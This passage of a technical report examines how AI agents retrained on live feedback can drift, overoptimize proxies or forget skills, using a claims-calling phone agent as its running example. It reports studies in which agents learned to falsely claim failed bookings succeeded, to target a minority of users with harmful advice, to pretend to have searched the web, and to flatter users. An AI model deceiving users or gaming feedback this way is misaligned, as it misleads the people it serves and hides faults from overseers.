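where *d* measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. More exactly, *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α reflects how well the proxy guides training at first, and β how quickly its guidance goes bad.

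The curve peaks at log *d* = α/β − 1, and the gold score returns to its starting value at log *d* = α/β. The second distance is *e* (about 2.7) times the first, whatever the values of α and β. If the formula holds that far out, a company that trains its model 2.7 times as far as it should loses everything it gained. The company also can't see this happening, because outside an experiment it can measure only the proxy score.

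Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point only had the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't raise the gold score the model reached at a given distance from that point. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their settings.

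Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization with a separate reward model also fits methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with GPT-4's judgments used as a proxy for the true reward. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

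How much does additional feedback help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the company allows. Once *K* passes roughly log *M*, moving the model further brings no reliable gain and risks making it worse. Increasing the data from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The researchers proved matching limits in a simplified model and then tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It fitted the results very well, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation.

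That analysis assumes the company collects its comparisons in advance. Cursor gathers new reactions to each checkpoint, so if Composer drifts into behaviour that the old data didn't cover, the next batch will include reactions to it. This helps, since the proxies in these experiments went wrong mainly because they were trained on too little data. In the claims example, though, the staff accept the wrong status every time, so new calls repeat the error.

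### Failed bookings that users couldn't see

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what an agent learns when users can't see its mistakes. In one experiment, a simulated user asked the agent to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool, which the user couldn't see, returned an error. If the agent admitted the error, the user tended to give it a thumbs-down.

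The researchers repeatedly collected conversations with the current model, used the user's feedback to label the best and worst ones, and trained the model on them. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and almost always behaved well on this task. During training, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it hadn't tried to book yet, or to question whether the user should go, for example because of the weather in New York.

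In a different experiment, the model acted as a therapist for users who wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Only 2% of the users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and gave them harmful advice, but still treated the other 98% properly. Anyone who checked an average sample of its conversations would probably have thought it was fine. Two standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one for toxicity also showed no difference from the original model.

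The researchers tried two remedies, with mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. The added examples did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a company false confidence.

The other remedy used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking experiment, the filter stopped the agent from falsely claiming success, but the agent learned to talk users out of booking instead. This tactic was harder for the filter to recognise, and probably for users too.

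These experiments show what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble and used language models to simulate the users. The targeting result depends on some real users rewarding harmful advice, which seems plausible for a small minority. The booking result depends only on users disliking bad news and being unable to see the tool, so it applies to almost any service agent.

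A milder version of the same behaviour later appeared in a real product, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, discusses this form of reward hacking, known as "calculator hacking". According to an OpenAI explanation quoted by the forum commenter Jayjader, a training bug had rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The model used its browser as a calculator and behaved as though it had searched the web. A user who saw only a sensible answer would have had little reason to doubt that the model had searched.

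The OpenAI researchers tested a way to catch such problems before release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then checked the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. They found that this method would have exposed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out.

Estimating how often it would happen was much harder. For a later model, GPT-5.4, the method predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A company replaying old insurer calls with a new agent would have the same difficulty, because the recordings don't include the menu's response to a key the old agent didn't press.

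### ChatGPT's flattering update

A company's checks can also miss visible behaviour. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

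OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed to the model's sycophancy. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift, and memory made it worse in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment separating the causes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

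Before launch, offline tests raised no alarm, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI gave the positive test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

Those numbers were not fully independent of the training. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If a model has learned to earn thumbs-up, a good result on thumbs-up partly confirms that the training worked as designed. As with Meta's hearts, it doesn't show whether the answers got better. The testers applied a different standard, which is probably why they noticed something that didn't show up in the ratings.

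In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good, a commitment that would have changed the decision in April.

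### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues recognise that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, since it can exploit any part of the system that collects and scores the data. But they argue that the hacking is also more likely to be noticed. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, whereas real people trying to get something done will object, and their objections help developers find the flaw that the model exploited.

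This is a good argument for code, because programmers can see that an edit is missing or run a program and watch it fail, and Cursor usually hears from them within an hour of suggesting an edit. But Cursor's own two cases offer the argument limited support. Cursor credits monitoring rather than complaints with catching the excess clarifying questions, and it doesn't explain how it found the broken tool calls. Jackson and colleagues also point out that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but in both cases the reward didn't capture what users wanted.

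The GPT-4o update is mixed evidence. No simulator had detected the problem, but OpenAI recognised it within two days of full release, partly from user feedback. However, users in the earlier A/B test had seen the same behaviour and liked it. Users who enjoy a behaviour may not recognise it as a problem, and it can take them a while to find out that a pleasant answer was bad advice.

The argument doesn't hold when users can't see the failure. A traveller with a nonexistent booking will eventually find out, perhaps at the airport, and complain. But the traveller gave the thumbs-up at the end of the conversation, and a company that retrains every five hours could have trained on it many times before the traveller left home. The complaint can still help if someone traces it to the original conversation and corrects the score, which takes more work than reading a rating. Jackson and colleagues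 expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. That should help with code, but only if the result reveals the mistake.

On the claims line, the clinic's staff have no reason to doubt a wrong "paid", so nobody reports a bug. But a quarter of the successes logged for key 2 are false (20 out of every 80), so if the company checked 20 of those logged successes at random with the insurer, it would have a 99.7% chance of finding at least one error.

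## How behaviour drifts over many updates

An agent can pass every release test and still get worse over a year, or change in ways nobody chose. This gradual change is called *drift*. Inaccurate scores can cause it, as with the self-judging shopping agents whose skills decayed over Kongsilp's simulated year. But an agent can also drift when every recorded reward matches the true outcome, because menus change, training damages old skills, and the agent's own choices determine what data it learns from.

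### When the menu changes

Suppose the claims agent has learned to press 0 in 99% of calls, and the insurer then swaps the two options. Pressing 0 now gets the correct status in 60% of calls, and pressing 2 gets it in 75%. The agent's success rate immediately falls from about 75% to about 60%.

Retraining will fix this, but slowly, because the agent now rarely presses the other key. The slope that drives each update is only 0.0015 when the agent presses 0 in 99% of calls, compared with 0.0375 when it presses each key half the time. With the same step size of 4 as before, the agent needs about 180 updates to get back to pressing each key equally often. If it had been pressing 0 in only 90% of calls before the swap, it would need 23.

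An agent that tracks each key's success rate and presses the one with the better record may never switch from key 0 to key 2. Its recorded rate for key 0 falls towards 60%, but its old rate for key 2 is also about 60%, and it makes no new calls using key 2 that would show that key's improvement.

Giving recent results more weight helps with the first half of this problem. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested how quickly to discount old results. For each task, their system gives the agent either records of past attempts or one of three kinds of advice written from them, based on what worked on similar tasks. On simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded 96.0% of the time when a result lost half its weight after about 346 time steps. It did worse without discounting (88.7%) and with faster discounting, where the weight halved after about 69 steps (87.3%)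 or 34 steps (90.0%). The household tasks didn't change over time, so the best discount rate for a phone menu could be quite different.

### How an agent loses the better route

In the original menu, where key 0 is better, a new agent that tries key 0 twice has a 6.25% chance (0.25²) of failing both times. If the agent then gives up on key 0, it never returns to the better route, because every later call uses key 2 and provides no new information about key 0. Across 100 phone lines with these odds, about six agents would get stuck this way, each with a success rate 15 percentage points lower than it would have with key 0.

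An agent that underestimates the value of pressing a key stops pressing it, and so stops collecting the evidence that would correct the estimate. Overestimates tend to be corrected, because the agent keeps pressing the key and observes the failures.

Giving up on a key after any two failures in a row, rather than only after the first two, would be much worse. At a 75% success rate, two consecutive failures occur after 20 calls on average (1/0.25 + 1/0.25²), so the agent would almost certainly abandon the better key eventually. The same rule does much less harm if the agent can return to a key it has left. An agent that switches keys after every two straight failures stays with key 0 for 20 calls on average and with key 2 for 8.75, so it presses key 0 in about 70% of calls. It succeeds in 70.4% of all calls, compared with 60% for an agent stuck on key 2.

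A more systematic remedy adds a bonus to options that the agent has rarely tried. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou use a rule of this kind to choose between records and advice. In simplified form, each option's score is

average reward + *c* √(log *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the total number of attempts, *n* is the number that used this option, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the claims agent has made 100 calls. It pressed 0 in two of them, both failures, and pressed 2 in the other 98 with 60% success. With *c* = 0.5, key 0 scores 0.76 and key 2 scores 0.71, so the agent gives 0 another try. Wang and colleagues note that their own version, which also discounts old results, comes with no proof that it limits the total loss.

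A retrained model rarely drops an action completely, but giving it a very small probability has much the same effect. If the agent presses 0 in one call out of 1,000 and calls a line ten times a day, it will get one new result for key 0 on that line every 100 days. If it reserved 5% of calls for the key that looks worse, it would get one every other day. Once the agent has settled on the better key, this lowers its success rate by 0.75 percentage points, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for noticing when the menu changes.

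### When the agent changes its own data

People adapt to an agent. If clinic staff notice that it handles appeals badly, they will stop giving it appeals, and it will have fewer chances to learn how to handle them. A correct lesson can also become false when many agents act on it. If a vendor's agents share a note that hold times are shortest at 8:05, every clinic's agent will call at 8:05 and the hold will get longer. People can also cause drift on purpose by giving a learning agent false feedback.

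Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a mathematical framework for models that change the data they later learn from. They write *D*(θ) for the data that arise when a model with settings θ is in use. The *performative risk* is the model's average error on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ).

Here ℓ measures the error on one example *Z*. The best model has the lowest performative risk. A *stable point* is a model that produces data on which no other model has a lower average error. Retraining on those data returns the same model, so learning appears to have finished.

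Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose behaviour depends on the forecast to show that a stable point need not be the best model. In a version of their example with concrete numbers, one type of coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, and the model forecasts 0.5 + θ. For a second type, heads and tails are swapped. Repeated retraining from θ = 0 gives θ = 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25. The model then forecasts a 75% chance of heads for the first type, which matches how often heads comes up, so further retraining leaves the model unchanged.

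But θ = 1/3 would lower the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. That model forecasts an 83% chance of heads when the coin lands heads only 77% of the time, but its error is lower because the bolder forecast makes the coin more predictable. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call reducing error this way *steering*, as opposed to learning.

A clinic could run into the same problem. Suppose it has 100 simple and 100 complicated claims to check each week. Agent A completes 80% of the simple checks and 20% of the complicated ones, while agent B completes 75% and 60%. Staff who use A soon learn to give it only simple claims, and it completes 80 of them. B would have completed 75 of the same claims, so A looks better and retraining on those claims would not favour B. If the clinic used B, staff would hand over both kinds and B would complete 135 of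 the 200. A dashboard would still show a higher success rate for A (80%) than for B (67.5%).

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data the company collects there never contradicts the model. Calls made with A cannot show how staff would behave with B, so finding out requires deploying B in at least a few clinics.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles at a stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how much the data shift when the model's settings change, γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum, and β measures how strongly the slope of the error depends on the data. Each round then multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. Under related conditions, the stable point is also close to the best model. If any condition fails, retraining may never settle. The proof needs a bowl-shaped error, which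 a language model doesn't have, so the result can guide expectations for a phone agent but doesn't guarantee that its retraining will settle.

A newer result is more optimistic about models with a strong influence on their data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a video platform that predicts how long people will watch and promotes the videos with the highest predictions. Watch time then depends partly on a stable signal *f*\*, such as the quality of the video, and partly on the prediction itself. If retraining includes a penalty δ on large predictions, the new prediction is

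*f*ₜ₊₁ = (α*f*\* + β*f*ₜ) / (1 + δ),

where α is the strength of the signal and β (a different quantity from the one above) is the strength of the model's own influence. With α = 1, β = 2 and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit. With δ = 4, they settle at a third of *f*\*, and the remaining error shrinks by 60% each round. The predictions are too small, but they rank the videos correctly.

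This depends on the model influencing every video equally. Suppose one video would earn 5 minutes on its merits and another 4, and promotion adds 30% of the predicted time to the second video only. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 5 and 5.7 minutes (4/0.7), so the weaker video has the higher prediction. Hardt also assumes that the model never makes any kind of example disappear from the data, but examples of pressing 0 disappear once an agent stops pressing it. When the environment keeps changing, retraining can still remove the influence of its starting point, but it may have no single stable point to reach.

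### New training overwrites old skills

Many of a language model's skills share the same weights, so training on one task can worsen performance on another. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. This is probably why Kongsilp's agents got worse at telecom tasks while they trained on successful airline and retail conversations.

According to *RL's Razor* (2025), a model forgets more the further training moves it from the original model, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. The paper compared four training methods on science questions. Two used on-policy data and two used a fixed set of examples, and one method in each pair also learned from bad answers. The on-policy methods reached the same performance while staying closer to the original model and keeping more of its earlier abilities, whether or not they also learned from bad answers.

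*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion across several tasks and model families. Reinforcement learning did well on the new task and caused much less forgetting than *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The paper attributes this mainly to on-policy data rather than other features of reinforcement learning, such as penalties for moving away from the original model.

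A likely explanation is that a model learning from its own attempts can only strengthen behaviour it already shows some of the time. If the claims agent has six ways of asking for a claim's status, training on its own successful calls makes the ones that work more common. Training on recordings of a skilled human caller would also push it towards that person's vocabulary and pacing, which don't help it get the status. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses this effect in a very simple model that outputs one token. Even when every example answer was correct, learning the style of the answers could shift the model's boundary between right and wrong answers and spoil earlier predictions. The paper doesn't establish that the same mechanism operates in full-size language models.

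These findings favour live retraining on fresh calls. *Retaining by Doing* also found that approximately on-policy data, such as attempts sampled at the start of each pass through the training set, can work. That should help vendors with too few calls to retrain every five hours. Learning from other agents' experience is riskier, which matters for a vendor that wants to train a new model on its old model's calls. On-policy training reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it, as Kongsilp's agents show.

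A direct remedy is *replay*, which mixes examples of old tasks into the new training data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains the model on its own answers to old tasks. The paper measures *backward transfer*, the average change in scores on earlier tasks after training on later ones. In the hardest test, a 7-billion-parameter model had a backward transfer of −13.93 without replay, −2.29 with a replay budget of 1%, and −0.65 with a budget of 10%. Phone companies could apply this cheaply by keeping a few hundred verified calls to each insurer, including those the agent now rarely calls. They would have to remove calls to menus that no longer exist, or replay would teach the agent the old route.

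Repeated updates can make a model less cautious. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that generate their own coding problems and train on them. Over 200 training steps, the models gradually became less likely to respond safely to harmful requests, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

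Shao and colleagues also tested an agent that operates a computer and trains on tasks built around its recent failures. After this training, the agent no longer avoided clicking on phishing sites, as it had before. Testing only whether it completed its tasks would not have revealed this change, because most tasks don't involve avoiding phishing sites.

### Errors that memory copies

Errors can also multiply in an agent's memory. The agent retrieves a flawed record, imitates it, and stores the result as a new record. The next agent to search the memory finds two examples of the same mistake.

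Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured this with three agents built on GPT-4o-mini. One answered clinicians' questions about medical records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a computer network. The researchers varied what went into memory over 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. When a new task resembled a stored one, all three agents tended to produce output similar to the stored output.

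| What the agent stores | Medical records, accuracy (%) | Driving, success rate (%) | Network attacks, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (a fixed set of initial examples) | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

On all three tasks, agents that stored every attempt did worse than agents with a fixed memory, though only barely on network attacks. To check whether errors were spreading, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving runs but replaced each retrieved attempt with the correct path. For the agent that stored everything, the gap between the two versions widened as the run went on. The best results came from checking attempts against known answers, which a live phone agent doesn't have. Having a language model approve attempts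 instead nearly doubled accuracy on medical records, but the driving agent still did worse than it did with a fixed memory.

Whether deleting bad records helps depends on the same judgement. When Xiong and colleagues deleted records that had led to poor results, accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7% with the strict check, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% with a language model as the judge.

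A false rule may return even after someone deletes it from an agent's memory. Suppose the rule is that only key 2 reaches the claims department. Someone deletes it, but the records of 200 calls in which the agent obeyed it remain. Those records show that the agent always pressed 2 and usually succeeded, so a language model that summarises them may write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this *error reproduction*. They found associations between old and new rules that fit this account, but did not prove that the old rules caused the new ones.

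Their remedy is to keep the records of past attempts but discard the advice after each task. The next task gets fresh advice from the records, or none. They tested this on the household tasks and a simulated shop, comparing it with an otherwise similar system that stored its advice for reuse.

| Success rate after ten rounds (%) | Advice discarded | Advice kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7 | 26.7 |
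| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Discarding advice worked better every time, by a wide margin for the weaker model. It doesn't remove the feedback loop entirely, because advice used once still influences the record of that attempt. It would also be a poor way to handle opening hours, which an agent shouldn't have to work out from old calls every time it dials.

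Facts like these need an expiry date. A note that the line opens at 9 could lapse after a month unless a recent call has confirmed it. Expiry also helps with lock-in, because when the note "0 doesn't work" lapses, the agent has a reason to try 0 again. Xiong and colleagues tested a related rule that deletes records the agent has rarely retrieved. The rule cut the medical agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering its accuracy. For phone lines, a note's age is probably a better basis for deleting it than how often the agent uses it, since a clinic may call some insurers only a few times a year.

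Memory can also change behaviour abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that after round 50 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings. This was one simulated run with a small test, so it shows that a single lucky reward can have this effect but doesn't establish how often that happens.

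In a separate experiment, a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it built up strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules is an easy change, but it raised the rate only to 66.9%, leaving most of the drop in place.

### Why release tests miss slow change

Most companies test an update before releasing it, and the natural baseline is the current version. If the test allows each version to score one percentage point lower than the last, the score can fall 30 points over 30 updates without any update failing. With an update every five hours, as at Cursor, that would take just over six days.

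A company might release an update that lowers the success rate by one point because it can't detect the drop. Suppose it tests the old and new versions on 1,000 calls each, with the threshold set so that only 5% of harmless updates raise a false alarm. If the true success rate has fallen from 75% to 74%, the test will detect the drop only about 13% of the time. Most updates this harmful will pass, and the few alarms they raise will be hard to distinguish from false ones.

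The same test is far more useful when it compares each candidate with a fixed reference version, because the losses add up. After five such updates, the agent is five points below the reference, and the test detects this about 80% of the time. After ten, it almost always does. The company should also keep comparing each candidate with the previous version, since a sudden drop matters even if the agent is still better than the reference.

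An old version used as the reference will do badly on a rearranged menu, so a newer version can beat it there despite having lost skills elsewhere. Testing both versions on a fixed set of old tasks as well as on current calls would expose the loss.

Large failures can also get through if a company tests enough updates. Suppose a release test catches 95% of harmful updates. The chance that at least one of 100 harmful updates gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If one update in ten is harmful, a company that tests one update every five hours will produce 100 harmful ones in about seven months.

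That calculation assumes that each harmful update has the same independent 5% chance of passing. In practice, a test may catch nearly all of one kind of failure and none of another. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, and repeating its other tests would not have helped. Release tests also miss changes in memory, because an agent can write a harmful note between releases. A company whose agent relies on notes therefore has to test the live agent, including its memory, on a regular schedule.

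When a bad update gets through, the usual response is a *rollback* to an earlier checkpoint. This restores the weights, but not the rest of the system. The bad version may have written notes that the restored one will read, and its calls may be in the next batch of training data. So the company needs to save a copy of the memory with each checkpoint and label every call with the version that made it, so that it can remove the suspect calls. It also has to decide how far back to go. The last good version is easy to identify after a sudden collapse, but hard to identify after 30 small losses, because each version is only slightly worse than the one before.

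## What can be guaranteed, and under which assumptions

Returning to an old checkpoint limits the damage after a bad update. A buyer might prefer a proof, before release, that learning will help or at least do no harm. Such proofs exist, but each covers a particular learning method under particular conditions, and phone agents rarely meet all of those conditions.

### Choosing between keys on a fixed menu

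The strongest guarantee is for an agent that faces the same choice on every call, such as whether to press 0 or 2. Researchers call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem. The agent's *regret* is how many fewer successes it can expect than if it always pressed the best key.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule called UCB1. It tries each option once and then always picks the one with the highest value of

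average reward + √(2 ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of calls so far and *n* is the number that used this option. This is the bonus for rarely tried options described earlier, with *c* = √2. Auer and colleagues proved that each inferior option adds at most

(8 ln *N*) / Δ + (1 + π²/3) Δ

to the regret, where Δ is the gap between its success rate and the best one. In the claims example Δ is 0.15, so the limit is 53.3 ln *N* + 0.64.

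| Calls to the same line | Limit on expected successes lost | Limit on average shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 369 | 36.9 |
| 10,000 | 492 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 615 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 737 | 0.07 |

The average shortfall goes to zero, so this is a proof that an agent improves from its own experience. The proof assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each key has the same expected reward on every call, regardless of what happened on earlier calls.

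For small numbers of calls, though, the limit is useless. An agent that pressed the wrong key every time would lose only 150 successes in 1,000 calls. The limit is lower than that agent's losses only after about 2,800 calls, which would take a clinic more than nine months at ten calls a day.

UCB1 may do much better than its guarantee. *A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2011) points out that the guarantee depends only on the gap between options, not on other information about their rewards. But a 1985 theorem of Lai and Robbins implies that even the best rule eventually loses about 2.8 ln *N* successes in this example, or roughly 26 in 10,000 calls. This loss never stops growing, because the agent has to keep checking the key that looks worse.

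Auer and colleagues also tested a modified UCB1 that did substantially better in nearly all their experiments, but they couldn't prove a regret bound for it. A company that wants the best results may therefore have to use an algorithm without a proven bound.

The guarantee also becomes much weaker as the number of routes grows. A menu with four prompts and ten keys at each has 10,000 routes, so UCB1 would need 10,000 calls just to try each one once. UCB1 is better suited to choosing between a few known routes than to finding a route through an unfamiliar menu.

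If an agent keeps exploring at a fixed rate, its shortfall never vanishes. The agent that reserves 5% of calls for the worse key keeps losing 0.75 percentage points, which comes to 750 successes in 100,000 calls. Auer and colleagues avoid this by letting the rate of random exploration fall in proportion to 1/*N*, but this works only if the menu never changes.

### Choosing between keys on a changing menu

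Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, allow success rates to change. They compare the agent with an ideal caller who always knows which key is currently best. They measure change with a *variation budget* *V*, which adds up the largest change in any key's success rate from each call to the next. In the claims example, *V* increases by 0.15 each time the insurer swaps the two keys.

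With *K* keys and *N* calls, the smallest worst-case regret that any rule can guarantee is of the order of

(*KV*)^(1/3) *N*^(2/3).

Besbes and colleagues proved that this is a lower limit and found a rule that nearly reaches it. The formula leaves out a constant, so it doesn't give the number of lost calls, but it does show that, for a fixed amount of change, halving the average shortfall takes eight times as many calls.

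If the insurer keeps rearranging its menu every few months, *V* grows in proportion to the number of calls. The worst-case average shortfall then doesn't go to zero, however long the agent learns. The agent may still do far better than one that doesn't learn, but it uses part of its experience to regain performance it lost when the menu changed.

The rule that Besbes and colleagues analysed discards all old results at regular intervals instead of gradually discounting them. For two keys, 10,000 calls and 20 swaps (*V* = 3), it would restart every 249 calls and choose a key at random in 5.7% of calls. In simulations with two options whose success rates rose and fell in waves, regret grew at about the predicted rate.

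To set the interval, the company has to know roughly how much the menu will change. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) gives sharper results when the amount of change is known, but only partly resolves the case where it is unknown. It also assumes that all changes in the environment are set in advance, regardless of what the agent does. This assumption fails if the agents' own calls change the hold times.

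### Updates small enough to be safe

Retraining a language model can change its behaviour throughout a call. A better choice at one prompt may take the agent to a part of the menu that it handles badly, so adding up the apparent improvements at each prompt can give a wrong estimate of the overall improvement.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved a limit on this error in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. In their setting, each turn of delay multiplies a reward's value by a *discount factor* γ. With γ = 0.95, the agent in effect looks about 20 turns ahead. The *advantage* of an action is how much better the agent can expect to do by taking it than by following its current policy.

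Let *L* be the new policy's predicted performance, assuming that it reaches each situation as often as the old policy did. Its actual average reward is then at least

*L* − [4εγ / (1 − γ)²] α².

Here ε is the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative, in any situation, and α is the most probability that the update moves between actions in any situation. If *L* rises by more than the penalty, the average reward must rise too. Kakade and Langford proved a similar bound in 2002, but only for policies that mix the old policy with a new one.

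The penalty is enormous for long tasks. At γ = 0.95 it is 1,520εα². Suppose the choice between 0 and 2 comes first in the call, no later choice matters more, and the agent starts by pressing each key half the time. Then ε is 0.075, so the penalty is 114α², while moving α of the probability to key 0 raises *L* by 0.15α. (Discounting shrinks both numbers equally, so it can be ignored here.)

The update with the largest guaranteed gain has α = 0.00066, which raises the probability of pressing 0 from 50% to 50.07%. Reaching 90% this way would take about 850 updates, compared with 22 in the earlier calculation. The company would also have to know every advantage exactly, but in practice it can only estimate them from noisy calls.

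Schulman and colleagues wrote that the theoretical penalty would make the steps "very small", so they replaced it with a fixed limit on how far each update can move the policy, measured by KL divergence. Enforcing this limit in every situation was impractical, so they limited the average across situations. The resulting method usually improved the policy steadily on simulated robots and Atari games, but the proof does not apply to it.

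*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced a popular successor, explains that it is hard to choose one penalty strength that works across different problems, or even throughout learning on a single problem, because the problem changes along the way. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) recovered part of the theory by proving a limit on how much worse one such step can make the policy. This limit helps protect against a sudden collapse, but it permits small losses, which can add up over many updates.

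Recent work has applied these ideas to newer kinds of agents. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) builds on the bound for language-model agents and also requires each update to be small. *Deep SPI* (2025) proves a guarantee for agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to improve. It requires that no update multiply an action's probability by 1/γ or more. At γ = 0.95, an agent that presses 0 in 50% of calls could press it in no more than 52.6% after one update. This is a much larger step than in the claims calculation, but the learned model also has to be accurate. A phone agent would need a good model of the insurer's menu and of the person who answers.

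### Testing an update on old calls

A company can also let its training method propose any update, and release only those that pass a statistical test. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes such a procedure. The company chooses a minimum performance and an acceptable risk, such as 5%. The procedure then either proposes a policy or reports that it found none, and the chance that it proposes one below the minimum is at most 5%.

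It uses a fifth of the recorded calls to search for a promising candidate and the rest to test that candidate once. If the company instead tested two candidates on the same calls, each with a 5% risk of wrongly passing, the risk of approving a bad one could be as high as 10%.

The test needs a lower limit on the candidate's success rate. A simple one comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Auer and colleagues also used. If *n* independent results lie between 0 and *b*, the observed average exceeds the true one by more than

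*b* √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

with probability at most δ. For 1,000 calls scored 0 or 1 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 3.9 percentage points. If a new version succeeds in 75% of 1,000 calls, the company can be 95% confident that its true rate is at least 71.1%. That is better than the 67.5% of an agent that presses each key half the time.

Collecting those 1,000 calls exposes real callers to a version that may be worse. *Off-policy evaluation* avoids this by reusing the old version's calls and weighting them with the same kind of weights that correct for stale data in training.

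Suppose the old version presses 0 in 50% of calls and the new one in 90%, and both press 2 otherwise. A call that used 0 gets a weight of 1.8, and a call that used 2 gets 0.2. The weights multiply over a call, so four such choices can produce a weight of 1.8⁴, or about 10.5.

If weights can reach 10, the weighted results lie between 0 and 10, and the margin on 1,000 calls grows to 39 points. An estimate of 75% then guarantees only that the true rate is at least 36%, far below the rate of the version the company wants to replace. Bringing the margin back to 3.9 points would take 100,000 old calls.

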